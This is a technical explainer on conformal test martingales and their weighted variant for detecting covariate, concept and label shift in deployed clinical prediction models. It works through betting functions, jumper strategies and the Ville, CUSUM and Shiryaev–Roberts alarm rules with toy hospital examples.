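# Weighted conformal test martingales: detecting distribution shift online, and what they cannot flag

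## What can change after a model is deployed

A conformal test martingale is a running number that measures evidence against the assumption that new cases follow the same distribution as the cases used to check a predictive model. It updates with each new case, and a large value is grounds for an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a weighted version that adjusts for a mild change in the kind of case that comes in and is meant to raise an alarm only when that adjustment fails to account for the data.

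A developer trains a model, checks it on examples with known answers, and releases it. After that, the model stays fixed, but the conditions it works in can change. Cases arrive one at a time, each with an input, X, and a label, Y, which the model predicts. For a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, X might include a patient's age, vital signs and lab results, and Y might be whether sepsis develops.

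The data a deployed model receives can change within weeks, as it did in US hospitals in the spring of 2020. In April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial warning system, after nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and that alone can explain the higher share. Wong and colleagues showed that the data had changed, but they did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not establish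 whether its predictions had become worse.

Only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a 2024 review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Dolin and colleagues write that clinicians often check the tools by hand and at irregular intervals, so a decline in performance may already have hurt patients by the time anyone notices. Evidence from before deployment is also limited. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which covers FDA clearances up to December 2025, only three of those devices had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission.

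A large part of the difficulty is that labels can arrive late or never. A hospital can check a forecast of tonight's bed occupancy in the morning, but it has to wait three months to check a prediction about the next 90 days, so researchers sometimes use a proxy such as readmission within 30 days. Other labels never arrive because it would be too expensive to have a specialist review every case again. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses that situation. Any monitor that uses prediction errors has to wait for labels, because it can't compute the errors without them.

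### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label. It splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each label for a given input. P(Y) is how common each label is overall, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs with a given label. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

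| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the distribution of X | Y given X | a hospital begins to admit more young adults |
| Concept shift | Y given X | nothing has to | a new strain makes sepsis likelier at the same age and with the same vital signs |
| Label shift | the distribution of Y | X given Y | flu becomes more common in winter, with the same symptoms |

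Definitions of concept shift vary. Dolin and colleagues use the term "concept drift" only for cases where P(X) stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the literature often doesn't specify what happens to the factors that a definition leaves out. The table uses a wider sense, in which concept shift is any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. This sense suits monitoring better because a new disease can change both who comes to hospital and what happens to them there.

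Label shift overlaps with covariate shift and concept shift. If flu becomes three times as common in winter, a given cough is more likely to be flu, so P(Y|X) changes even though the symptoms of flu stay the same. A label shift is therefore usually also a concept shift. But if the input fully determines the label, P(Y|X) does not change and the label shift is a pure covariate shift.

Pure cases of any one kind of shift are probably rare. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of an epidemic in which both the prevalence of a disease and its symptoms change, the latter because of mutation or partially effective drugs. Neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds in that case. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the same criticism of the two assumptions and studies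 a class of shifts that combines them.

### Scores, prediction sets and coverage

Judging whether predictions have become worse requires a measure of how good they were. Conformal test martingales use the same measure as conformal prediction, a technique that expands a model's single guess into a set of plausible labels.

Conformal prediction uses a *nonconformity score*, a number that measures how strange an example is given the model's prediction. A common choice is the size of the error: if the model predicts a hospital stay of 6 days and the patient stays 9, the score is 3. The method compares each new score with those of a *calibration set*, a batch of labelled examples separate from the training data, such as 99 past patients whose length of stay is known. The *prediction set* for a new patient contains every length of stay whose score is not unusually large compared with those 99.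 If the cutoff is the tenth-largest calibration score, and that score is 4 days, the set around a prediction of 6 days runs from 2 to 10 days.

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true label. In this example it is 90%. If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order from smallest to largest (leaving ties aside). It therefore has a one in ten chance of being among the ten largest, in which case her true length of stay falls outside the set.

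The exact term for "of a piece with the other 99" is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the data does not change their joint distribution. If a clerk shuffled the 100 files, no one could tell the order of admission from their contents. Independent draws from one distribution are the usual case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, given exchangeability, the method reaches its target coverage without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. This holds even for a poor model, but its large errors on the calibration set make its prediction sets wide.

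The coverage guarantee is an average over patients, so coverage can be high in one group and low in another. The guarantee no longer holds once the incoming data stop resembling the calibration set.

### Benign and harmful shifts

Any of the three shifts breaks exchangeability if it begins after calibration, but coverage does not necessarily fall. A *benign shift* leaves intact the reliability of the predictions, measured here by coverage, while a *harmful shift* reduces it.

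Podkopaev and Ramdas put the line between them in a form that a test can use. Choose a loss, such as 1 when the prediction set misses the label and 0 when it contains it. The average loss is the risk, and for this particular loss the risk is one minus the coverage. With R_S for the risk on the original data, R_T for the risk on the new data and ε for a tolerance that the user picks, a shift is harmful when

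R_T > R_S + ε

and benign otherwise. With an original coverage of 90% and a tolerance of two percentage points, a shift counts as harmful once coverage drops below 88%. Later work keeps to this approach: *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines harm as an excessive loss of performance.

Which factor moved does not determine whether a shift is harmful. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this by simulating three changes to a sepsis model whose only input is the patient's age. In the first, a covariate shift, the population tilts toward young adults. The training data contain plenty of young adults, whose sepsis risk is low and varies little, so the predictions remain reliable and no alarm is needed. In the second, the hospital receives patients much older than those in the training data. This is also a covariate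 shift, since the risk at each age is unchanged, but the model was not fitted to these ages and its predictions fail. In the third, the ages stay the same, but a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children causes a harmful concept shift.

Prinster and colleagues consider concept shifts generally harmful, which is a sensible presumption, but the definition of concept shift doesn't require harm. For example, a vaccine that made the course of an infection milder and more uniform would change P(Y|X) and could well increase coverage.

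### A hospital with two groups of patients

In a toy example, half of a hospital's patients are young, half are old, and age group is the only input. The score takes two values: high when the prediction is far off and low when it is close. It is high with probability 0.1 for a young patient and 0.5 for an old one, so the overall probability is 0.3. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the score is low, so coverage is 70%. That is too low for a real hospital, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

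Only two things can change here, the mix of ages and the chance of a high score within an age group. A change in the mix alone is a covariate shift. It is benign if it brings in more young people, for whom the model does well, and harmful if it brings in enough old people. Since the model and the score are both fixed, the chance of a high score within an age group (0.1 or 0.5) can change only if the distribution of labels in that group changes, which is a concept shift.

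### Why the test has to suit a stream

Suppose the hospital runs a standard test every week, at the 5% level, to check whether its error rate has gone up. The 5% is the chance of a false alarm in a single test on a sample whose size the analyst fixed beforehand. Each further test adds another chance of a false alarm, so if nothing has changed, twenty tests on separate batches would produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

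Repeated tests on a single growing data set use overlapping data, so the false-alarm rate climbs more slowly than it would with independent tests, but it keeps climbing. The test statistic keeps fluctuating as data arrive, and given enough time it crosses any fixed threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, gives the false-alarm rate for unlimited data as 100%. In its simulations, the rate was more than double its nominal level by 10,000 observations, which a busy service may receive in a morning.

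Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the effect of checking a bound repeatedly, as one would when monitoring. They drew yes-or-no data with a true mean of 0.6 and used the usual normal approximation to compute a lower bound that should exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. The bound met this limit when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they rechecked it as each sequence grew toward 1,000 observations, the share of sequences in which it had exceeded the true mean at some point soon passed 10%. A bound designed for continual checking stayed within the limit in both cases. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) finds the same pattern in survey research when results are checked after every ten respondents. Ordinary p-values produce far too many false positives, while p-values designed for repeated checks keep the false positive rate below 5%.

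An analyst can pay for the extra looks by dividing the permitted error among them. This is valid but wasteful, because it takes no account of how much the looks have in common. In the simulations of Podkopaev and Ramdas the corrected bounds were clearly looser than the bound designed for continual checking, and a looser bound means a longer wait before a real change shows. A monitor on a stream needs a limit on the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm:

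P(an alarm at some time t, although the null hypothesis is true) ≤ δ

The null hypothesis describes the conditions that should raise no alarm. A procedure is anytime-valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most δ, the false-alarm probability the user will accept. Conformal test martingales achieve this for the null hypothesis of exchangeability by betting on a sequence of p-values.

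### Three tasks for a monitor

A monitor can avoid statistical false alarms and still raise alarms that its users don't need. If a test of exchangeability raises an alarm over the influx of young adults, it is statistically correct, because the data did change. But the alarm is a nuisance to the people who run the model, and if this happens often, they will stop paying attention. Prinster and colleagues therefore set a monitor three tasks: to adapt to mild or benign change without an alarm, to detect harmful change quickly, and to identify the cause so that whoever repairs the model knows where to begin.

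Podkopaev and Ramdas track the risk directly, so their method ignores benign changes by design. It is less helpful for identifying the cause of a harmful change. Coverage can fall by the same amount whether the patients are older or the strain is new, but the remedies differ. If the patients are older, the remedy is to add training data on older patients, and the existing records remain valid for the ages they cover. A new strain makes even those records misleading.

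Dolin and colleagues doubt that conformal martingales can do better. They object that the signal does not separate covariate shift from concept shift, and that exchangeability is a fragile assumption in hospitals, where cases are correlated over time and within sites. They prefer two-sample tests that compare data from before and after deployment. The weighted martingale is an attempt to address the first objection. It does not address the second, because the null hypothesis that Prinster and colleagues test in practice still assumes that cases are independent draws, both before and after the change.

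## How a conformal test martingale turns scores into an alarm

The weighted martingale modifies a construction two decades older. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) traces it to *Testing exchangeability on-line*, a 2003 paper by Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019), the preprint of a review later published as *Testing randomness online*, sets out the theory of the method and its alarm rules. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to deciding when to retrain a deployed model.

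A conformal test martingale computes a p-value from each new nonconformity score, bets on that p-value, and multiplies its wealth by the outcome of the bet.

### From a score to a p-value

The *conformal p-value* of a new case is the share of scores that are at least as large as the new one, with a random number to break ties. If there are n scores and the last one, sₙ, belongs to the new case,

pₙ = ( #{i : sᵢ > sₙ} + θ · #{i : sᵢ = sₙ} ) / n

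Here # counts the scores that meet the condition, and θ is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The count of equal scores includes the new score itself.

Suppose a model's forecasts of five hospital stays missed by 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 days, and the sixth forecast misses by 4 days. One of the six scores is larger than 4, and two, including the new one, equal 4. If θ happens to be 0.6, the p-value is (1 + 0.6 × 2)/6, or about 0.37. Depending on θ, it could have been anywhere between 1/6 and 1/2. Unusually large misses get small p-values. For example, a miss of 7 days would have been the largest of the six scores, so its p-value would have been below 1/6.

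The random number θ matters most when the score takes only a few values. In the hospital with two age groups, the score is high for 30% of patients and low for the rest. Given a large calibration set, a patient with a high score gets a p-value of about 0.3 × θ, which lies between 0 and 0.3, and a patient with a low score gets one between 0.3 and 1. Since 30% of patients fall in the lowest 30% of the interval and the other 70% fall in the rest, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

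Because the p-values are randomized, two analysts with the same data can get different ones. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) lists randomization as a possible disadvantage compared with conformal e-testing, a related method that replaces the p-values with another measure of evidence. But randomization also gives the p-values an exactly known distribution when nothing has changed.

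### Why the p-values are uniform and independent

Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and uniform on [0,1]. The proof is easiest to follow backwards in time. Suppose we first draw the n scores as an unordered collection and then put them in order. Exchangeability makes every order equally likely, so each score has the same chance of being last.

If there are no ties, the number of scores larger than the last one is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n − 1. The p-value is then equally likely to fall in each of n intervals of width 1/n, and θ spreads it evenly within its interval. If k scores are tied, they share k adjacent intervals, and θ spreads the p-value evenly over all of them. So pₙ is uniform whatever the scores in the collection are.

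Whichever score came last, the other n − 1 scores are still equally likely to be in any order. By the same argument, pₙ₋₁ is uniform even given pₙ. Repeating this step down to the first score shows that the p-values are independent.

The argument works because pₙ depends on the last score and the collection of all the scores, but not on the order of the earlier ones. A model trained on separate data and then left unchanged satisfies this condition. As with coverage, the model does not need to be accurate.

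The proof requires each new score to join the calibration set before the next case arrives. Many implementations keep the calibration set fixed instead, which is simpler but makes the p-values dependent on one another. Suppose a fixed set of 100 patients happens to contain 24 high scores although the true rate is 30%. About 30% of later patients will then get p-values below 0.25, indefinitely. A bettor with a small enough stake could profit from this without any change in the data. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, which presents a software package for such monitors, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn that the usual false-alarm bound need not hold with a fixed calibration set, and they describe their own curves for that case as illustrative.

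A growing calibration set also has a drawback, because it takes in cases from after a change. In one of the runs on wine data in *Retrain or not retrain*, the martingale rose after the change and then stopped growing, because the new kind of wine had become part of the calibration set.

The order of observations can also carry information unrelated to the model. If a hospital admits surgical patients in the morning and emergencies at night, the stream isn't exchangeable even in a stable year. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches, which removes patterns within a batch. Trends from one batch to the next remain, so shuffling only partly answers Dolin and colleagues' objection that exchangeability is fragile in hospitals.

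### What the bettor may look at

The bettor must choose each bet before seeing the next p-value, using only the earlier p-values. A bettor who also looked at the scores themselves could make money even when nothing had changed.

The first two patients in the toy hospital, with no calibration set, show this. Suppose the first patient has a high score. If the second patient's score is low, which has a 70% chance, her p-value lies between 0.5 and 1. If it is also high, the two scores tie and her p-value can be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that it exceeds 0.5 is therefore 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. If the first patient has a low score instead, the chance is only 35%. Someone who knew the first score could therefore profit by betting on the second p-value, even though both patients come from the same population. Knowing only the first p-value wouldn't help, because it is just the random number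 θ, and the chance would be 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 35% = 50%.

One might try to drop the p-values and bet on the raw scores. The trouble is that exchangeability covers every possible rate of high scores, and a bet has to be fair for all of them. Let W be the current wealth, W_H the wealth after a high score and W_L the wealth after a low one. A fair bet needs

q · W_H + (1 − q) · W_L = W

for every rate q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 1 this forces W_H = W, and as q approaches 0 it forces W_L = W. The only fair bet is no bet at all.

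The result also holds for scores with more than two values. Vovk notes that on the full data every martingale under exchangeability is constant. *Testing exchangeability* (2021), by Ramdas and colleagues, shows that allowing the bettor to lose on average does not help, because the wealth can then only stay level or fall. That paper instead uses an e-process, a measure of evidence that need not be a martingale but whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when one stops. Conformal test martingales avoid the problem by discarding information. A p-value records a score's rank but not its value, and the distribution of that rank is the same for every q.

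### Bets on a p-value

A *betting function* h gives the factor by which wealth changes for each possible p-value. It is never negative, and it integrates to one over [0,1]. If M is the wealth, with M₀ = 1, then after case t

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · h(pₜ)

When the p-values are uniform, the expected factor is the integral of the betting function h, which is 1. The expected wealth after the next case therefore equals the current wealth, so the process is a martingale. This holds for any betting function, so a poor choice reduces the monitor's power but never causes extra false alarms.

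The best betting function depends on how the p-values behave after a change. Vovk shows that the logarithm of wealth grows fastest, on average, when the betting function equals the actual density of the p-values. Gamblers know this as the Kelly criterion. If the p-values become uniform on [0, 0.5], their density is 2 on that interval and 0 elsewhere. Betting this density doubles the wealth with every case, taking it past 100 after seven. But a single p-value above 0.5 would reduce the wealth to zero permanently, so this bet makes sense only if the alternative is certain.

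In practice nobody knows the density in advance. The 2003 paper used power bets, κ · p^(κ−1) with κ between 0 and 1, which increase wealth when small p-values are common. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. A mixture of such bets raised wealth from 1 to about 2 × 10¹⁰ on a data set of 9,298 handwritten digits whose order is known not to be random. Later work estimated the density from past p-values. Vovk used a histogram, a simple version of this, on 740 absences at a Brazilian courier company. Wealth ended at 100.5, compared with 0.008 on the same records in random order, but the evidence appeared only after about the 650th absence.

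*WATCH* and *Retrain or not retrain* use a more cautious, linear bet:

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1

With ε = −1 the bettor bets on small p-values, with ε = 1 on large ones, and with ε = 0 not at all. When ε = −1, the factor falls linearly from 1.5 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 1, so no single case can reduce the wealth by more than half.

In the toy hospital, the bet on small p-values multiplies wealth by an average of 1.35 after a high score and 0.85 after a low one. At the original rate of high scores, the bet is fair, since 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1. If high scores become more common, the average factor rises above 1.

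How fast wealth grows depends on how far the p-values have moved. If every p-value is close to 0, wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 per case and passes 100 after 12 cases, since 1.5¹² is about 130. If the p-values are uniform on [0, 0.5], the factor varies between 1 and 1.5, and wealth takes about 21 cases to reach 100. The ideal bet would have needed seven, so the safer linear bet takes about 14 more cases.

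### The Simple and Composite Jumpers

The bettor doesn't know whether a change will make the p-values smaller or larger, or when it will come. The *Simple Jumper* deals with this by dividing its wealth among three accounts, one for each value of ε. Before each case, it pools a small fraction J of the money in each account, divides the pool equally among the three, and then bets with each account separately. Vovk and colleagues set J to 0.01.

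Suppose the first two p-values are both 0.1. The accounts start with a third each, and the first p-value multiplies them by 1.4, 1 and 0.6. The gain and the loss cancel, so the total is still 1, but the account that backs small p-values now holds 0.47 and the one that backs large p-values only 0.20. Because more money now backs small p-values, the second p-value raises the total to 1.11. The p-values alone thus shift the money toward the direction of the change. This shift takes a little time, so with every p-value near 0, the Simple Jumper needs 15 cases to pass 100 instead of 12.

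Redistribution keeps some money in every account, so the strategy can switch sides if the p-values change direction. It also moves money from the account that doesn't bet into bets that lose when nothing has changed. Vovk and colleagues simulated a million uniform p-values 100,000 times and found a median final wealth of about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, although the expected wealth is exactly 1. Extremely rare runs with enormous gains keep the average at 1. In the same simulations, ordinary arithmetic failed shortly before the 200,000th case because the wealth had fallen below the smallest positive number the computer could store. Programs avoid this by working with logarithms or rescaling the wealth from time to time.

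The right value of J depends on how quickly the data change, which is rarely known beforehand. The *Composite Jumper*, which Prinster and colleagues use, averages five Simple Jumpers with J equal to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The average of martingales built on the same p-values is also a martingale, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

A jumper with J = 1 redistributes its wealth equally before every case, so its bets for and against small p-values always cancel and its wealth stays at exactly 1. This jumper has a weight of one fifth in the composite's average, so the composite's wealth can never fall below 0.2.

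The floor makes the monitor look healthier than it is, because the money behind it is never really bet and so can't help the wealth recover. The slow jumpers are more useful after a long quiet period. With J = 0.0001, less than 0.01% of the money in the non-betting account leaves at each step, so the jumper's wealth is still at least 0.17 after 10,000 uneventful cases. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the typical wealth of a jumper with J = 0.01 shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁷ over the same period.

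### Changes that leave the average p-value at 0.5

The expected factor of a linear bet is 1 + ε(average p − 0.5), so it depends on the p-values only through their average. If their distribution changes but the average stays at 0.5, the expected factor is still 1, and the wealth tends to shrink as it does when nothing has changed.

This could happen if a model became more accurate for some patients and less accurate for others. Very small and very large errors would become more common, so the p-values would cluster near 1 and 0 while their average stayed the same.

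Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, extends the jumper to such cases with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves. Rescaled to the interval [0,1], each of them except the constant integrates to zero and stays between −1 and 1. Adding a suitable multiple of one to the number 1 therefore always gives a valid betting function. The first polynomial gives the linear bet. The second gives

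h(p) = 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1)

With ε = 0.5, this bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 when the p-value is at either end of the interval and by 0.75 when it is in the middle, so it gains when p-values cluster at the ends. With a negative ε, it gains when they cluster in the middle. The third and fourth polynomials respond to skewness and tail weight.

Hallberg Szabadváry tested the linear and quadratic bets on p-values from a U-shaped distribution with an average of 0.5. Wealth declined under the linear bet and grew exponentially under the quadratic bet. For that distribution, the quadratic bet with ε = 0.5 multiplies wealth by an expected factor of about 1.22 per case.

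A monitor can bet on several features at once, but the number of accounts grows quickly. Five values of ε for each of four polynomials require 625 accounts, and the best account receives only 1/625 of the money that the jumper redistributes. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this the jumping tax. The Variational Legendre Jumper addresses it by running a separate jumper for each polynomial and combining their average bets. With three polynomials, this reduces the number of accounts from 125 to 15.

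The paper's evidence from real data comes from a single collection of 6,497 wines. When white wines followed red ones, the linear jumper ended at about 10³⁹ and the version with three polynomials at about 10⁴⁹. Both values far exceed any sensible threshold, so the difference has little practical meaning. In a separate experiment with an alarm threshold of 100, the version with two polynomials needed a median of 83 wines to detect the change, and the linear jumper needed 86. The extra bets also lose more when the data don't change. On the shuffled wines, the linear jumper fell to about 10⁻⁸ and the version with three polynomials to about 10⁻¹⁹. Higher polynomials are mainly useful for detecting changes that a linear bet would miss altogether.

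### When to raise an alarm

One can read the wealth directly as evidence. Vovk suggests a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys on which a value below about 3 is hardly worth mentioning and a value above 100 is decisive. A monitor that runs unattended needs a fixed rule, though, and the simplest is to raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c. *Ville's inequality*, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville, limits the probability of a false alarm:

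P(Mₜ ≥ c at some time t) ≤ 1/c

The bettor can't make a fair game profitable by stopping as soon as the wealth reaches c, so the expected final wealth is at most the starting wealth of 1. If the wealth reaches c with probability π, the expected final wealth is also at least c · π, so π is at most 1/c. A threshold of 100 therefore keeps the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitor runs. Repeated weekly tests don't have this anytime-valid guarantee.

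The Ville rule's weakness is that it measures growth from the start of the stream. If a long quiet period has reduced the wealth to 0.001, the wealth has to grow by a factor of 100,000 after a change to set off an alarm at 100. Two older rules from industrial quality control measure growth from more recent starting points.

The *CUSUM* rule, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, divides the current wealth Mₜ by its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when this ratio, the CUSUM statistic, reaches c. If wealth has climbed from a low of 0.001 to 0.1, the statistic is 100, although the bettor has lost nine tenths of the original stake. The statistic also equals the wealth of a gambler who makes the same bets but tops up to 1 before any bet that would otherwise start with less.

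The *Shiryaev–Roberts* rule, from the 1960s, adds up the ratios instead of taking the largest. The sum equals the total value held by an investor who puts one new dollar into the martingale before every case and never withdraws any money. The rule raises an alarm when the sum reaches c.

| Rule | Alarm when | Guarantee while nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ville | Mₜ ≥ c | the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c |
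| CUSUM | the largest Mₜ/Mᵢ ≥ c | the expected time to a false alarm is at least c |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | the sum of all Mₜ/Mᵢ ≥ c | the expected time to a false alarm is at least c |

The guarantee also follows from the investor's accounts. Each dollar goes into a fair game, so after t cases the investment's expected value is t dollars. At the alarm the investment is worth at least c dollars, so on average the investor must have paid in at least c dollars, at one dollar per case. The expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed, called the *average run length*, is therefore at least c for this rule. The largest ratio never exceeds the sum, so with the same c the CUSUM rule raises its alarm no earlier, and its average run length is also at least c.

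*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that the two rules in their original forms need strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. The conformal versions need only exchangeability before the change, because they use p-values whose distribution is known when the data are exchangeable.

### False-alarm probability or average run length

A rule cannot have both guarantees. If it has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, then it never stops on at least 99% of unchanged streams, and its average run length is infinite. If its average run length is finite, it is certain to stop eventually, so its probability of a false alarm is 100%. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend a limit on the probability when a false alarm would have unacceptable consequences, and the average run length when users can tolerate occasional false alarms.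 In a hospital, the first might suit an alarm that takes a model out of service, and the second an alarm that prompts an analyst to look at some charts.

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm makes late changes harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show this with a monitor that starts a new martingale before every case, each with its own starting capital. If the starting capitals sum to at most 1, Ville's bound holds for the total, but the capitals must shrink toward zero, so martingales that start late receive very little. If every martingale starts with capital 1, late changes get the same weight as early ones, but the result is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which will eventually raise a false alarm.

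The same threshold therefore gives very different protection against false alarms under different rules. With c = 100, the Ville rule has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the Shiryaev–Roberts rule may raise one about every hundred cases. Users of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule need a threshold about as large as the number of cases they want between false alarms.

A rule can also have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. One that raised a false alarm at once on half of all streams and after two million cases on the other half would average about a million cases. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule can't raise that many early alarms, because the investor's accounts also limit the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases to m/c. With c equal to a million, that chance is at most 1% for the first 10,000 cases. The waiting time still varies widely.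 In 100,000 simulated streams with this threshold, Vovk and colleagues found a mean of 1.125 million cases, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000 cases and another quarter after 1.56 million.

For a model with a planned lifespan, a third option is to choose the threshold that gives the desired chance of a false alarm over that lifespan. Anyone can find this threshold by simulating the monitor in advance, because the p-values are independent and uniform when nothing has changed. For a lifespan of a million cases, Vovk and colleagues found that a CUSUM threshold of 400,000 raised a false alarm in 0.82% of simulated streams. The general guarantee for that threshold is only that the average run before a false alarm is at least 400,000 cases, so it is very conservative for CUSUM.

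Such a high threshold makes the CUSUM rule slow early in the stream, when the martingale used by the Ville rule still has most of its wealth. Vovk and colleagues therefore run both rules. They divide the training data into three parts and use each part in turn as the calibration set for a separate martingale. They retrain when two of the three martingales reach 100, or when two of the three CUSUM statistics reach their simulated threshold. Each martingale has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 by accident, so the expected number that do so is at most 0.03, and the chance that at least two do is at most 1.5%. The CUSUM rule adds at most another 1.5% over the planned lifespan, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 3%.

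One proposed rule between the two regimes uses a CUSUM threshold of 4n, where n is the number of cases so far. Its proposers calculate that it becomes more sensitive than a Ville threshold of 100 after roughly 900 uneventful cases, which may be only a few days of admissions in a large hospital.

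## What covariate shift and concept shift do to the martingale

All the alarm rules depend on how fast wealth grows after a change. That growth depends on the p-values, which only compare new scores with old ones and don't show why the scores changed or whether anyone is worse off. A standard martingale can therefore raise an alarm over an improvement, and in the toy hospital it does so sooner than over a deterioration of about the same size.

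### Two shifts in the toy hospital

Suppose the hospital has a large calibration set from before the change and keeps it fixed. As before, high scores then give p-values between 0 and 0.3, and low scores give p-values between 0.3 and 1. A change in the incoming patients affects only how many fall into each interval, not where the intervals lie.

In the harmless scenario, the share of young patients rises from 50% to 90%. The chance of a high score is still 0.1 for a young patient and 0.5 for an old one, so this is a pure covariate shift. The overall share of high scores falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 14%. In the harmful scenario, the mix of ages stays the same, but the chance of a high score for a young patient rises from 0.1 to 0.4. This is a concept shift, and it raises the overall share to 45%.

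| | No change | More young patients | Worse predictions for the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of high scores | 30% | 14% | 45% |
| Coverage | 70% | 86% | 55% |
| Average p-value | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.425 |
| Linear bet that gains | none | ε = 1 | ε = −1 |
| Patients until wealth reaches 100 | – | about 102 | about 163 |

The average p-value is 0.15 in the lower interval and 0.65 in the upper one, so in the harmless scenario it is 0.14 × 0.15 + 0.86 × 0.65 = 0.58. The last row takes a little more work. Wealth is a product of betting factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and what matters is the average logarithm of the factor. With ε = 1 the factor is 0.5 + p. Over the lower interval, its logarithm averages

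(1/0.3) · ∫ ln(0.5 + p) dp, from 0 to 0.3, = −0.4398

and over the upper interval it averages 0.1239. With ε = −1 the factor is 1.5 − p, and the two averages are 0.2980 and −0.1923. Weighting them by the share of patients in each interval gives the growth per patient:

- more young patients, ε = 1: 0.14 × (−0.4398) + 0.86 × 0.1239 = 0.0450
- worse predictions for the young, ε = −1: 0.45 × 0.2980 + 0.55 × (−0.1923) = 0.0283

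Wealth reaches 100 when its logarithm reaches 4.605. This typically takes about 102 patients (4.605/0.0450) in the harmless scenario and about 163 in the harmful one, but single runs vary a lot, with standard deviations of roughly 60 and 140 patients. If nothing changes, either bet loses 0.045 of log wealth per patient on average. A jumper would take longer to reach 100 in both scenarios because it has to find the right direction first.

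The alarm would come sooner in the harmless scenario than in the harmful one even if the best possible bet replaced the linear one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the best bet's growth rate equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores after and before the change, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely each new score has become. This rate is 0.0703 in the harmless scenario and 0.0498 in the harmful one, so even the best bet would need about 65 patients to raise the alarm in the first and 92 in the second.

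The wealth is no better at revealing the cause of a shift than the harm it does. If the hospital's young patients stay as they were but 87.5% of its patients are now old, the share of high scores is again 45%. The p-values then have the same distribution as under the concept shift, so betting on them cannot distinguish the two shifts.

Whether the winning bet is on small or large p-values gives some information about whether coverage has dropped. A hospital could bet only on small p-values, and its martingale would then lose money on the influx of young patients and raise no alarm. This works well in the toy hospital because a high score always means that the prediction set missed the label. With finer scores, small p-values are a less reliable sign of missed labels. If the prediction set allows errors of up to 4 days and typical errors grow from 1 day to 3, small p-values become more common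 although coverage hasn't changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested the standard martingale on real data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of healthcare spending. They changed the mix of respondents after the 500th test case. The martingale raised an alarm even though coverage of the unweighted prediction sets improved, rising above its 90% target.

### Simulations with almost no calibration data

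In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Podkopaev and Ramdas argued that conformal test martingales don't in general separate harmful shifts from benign ones. They simulated two overlapping classes of points and a classifier that is optimal when 25% of the points belong to class 1. A label shift then changed that percentage. Their set-up implies that accuracy falls from about 87% to 74% when the percentage rises to 75%. Their score was the probability the classifier gave to labels it ranked above the true one, and they used a mixture of power bets, which gains when small p-values are common.

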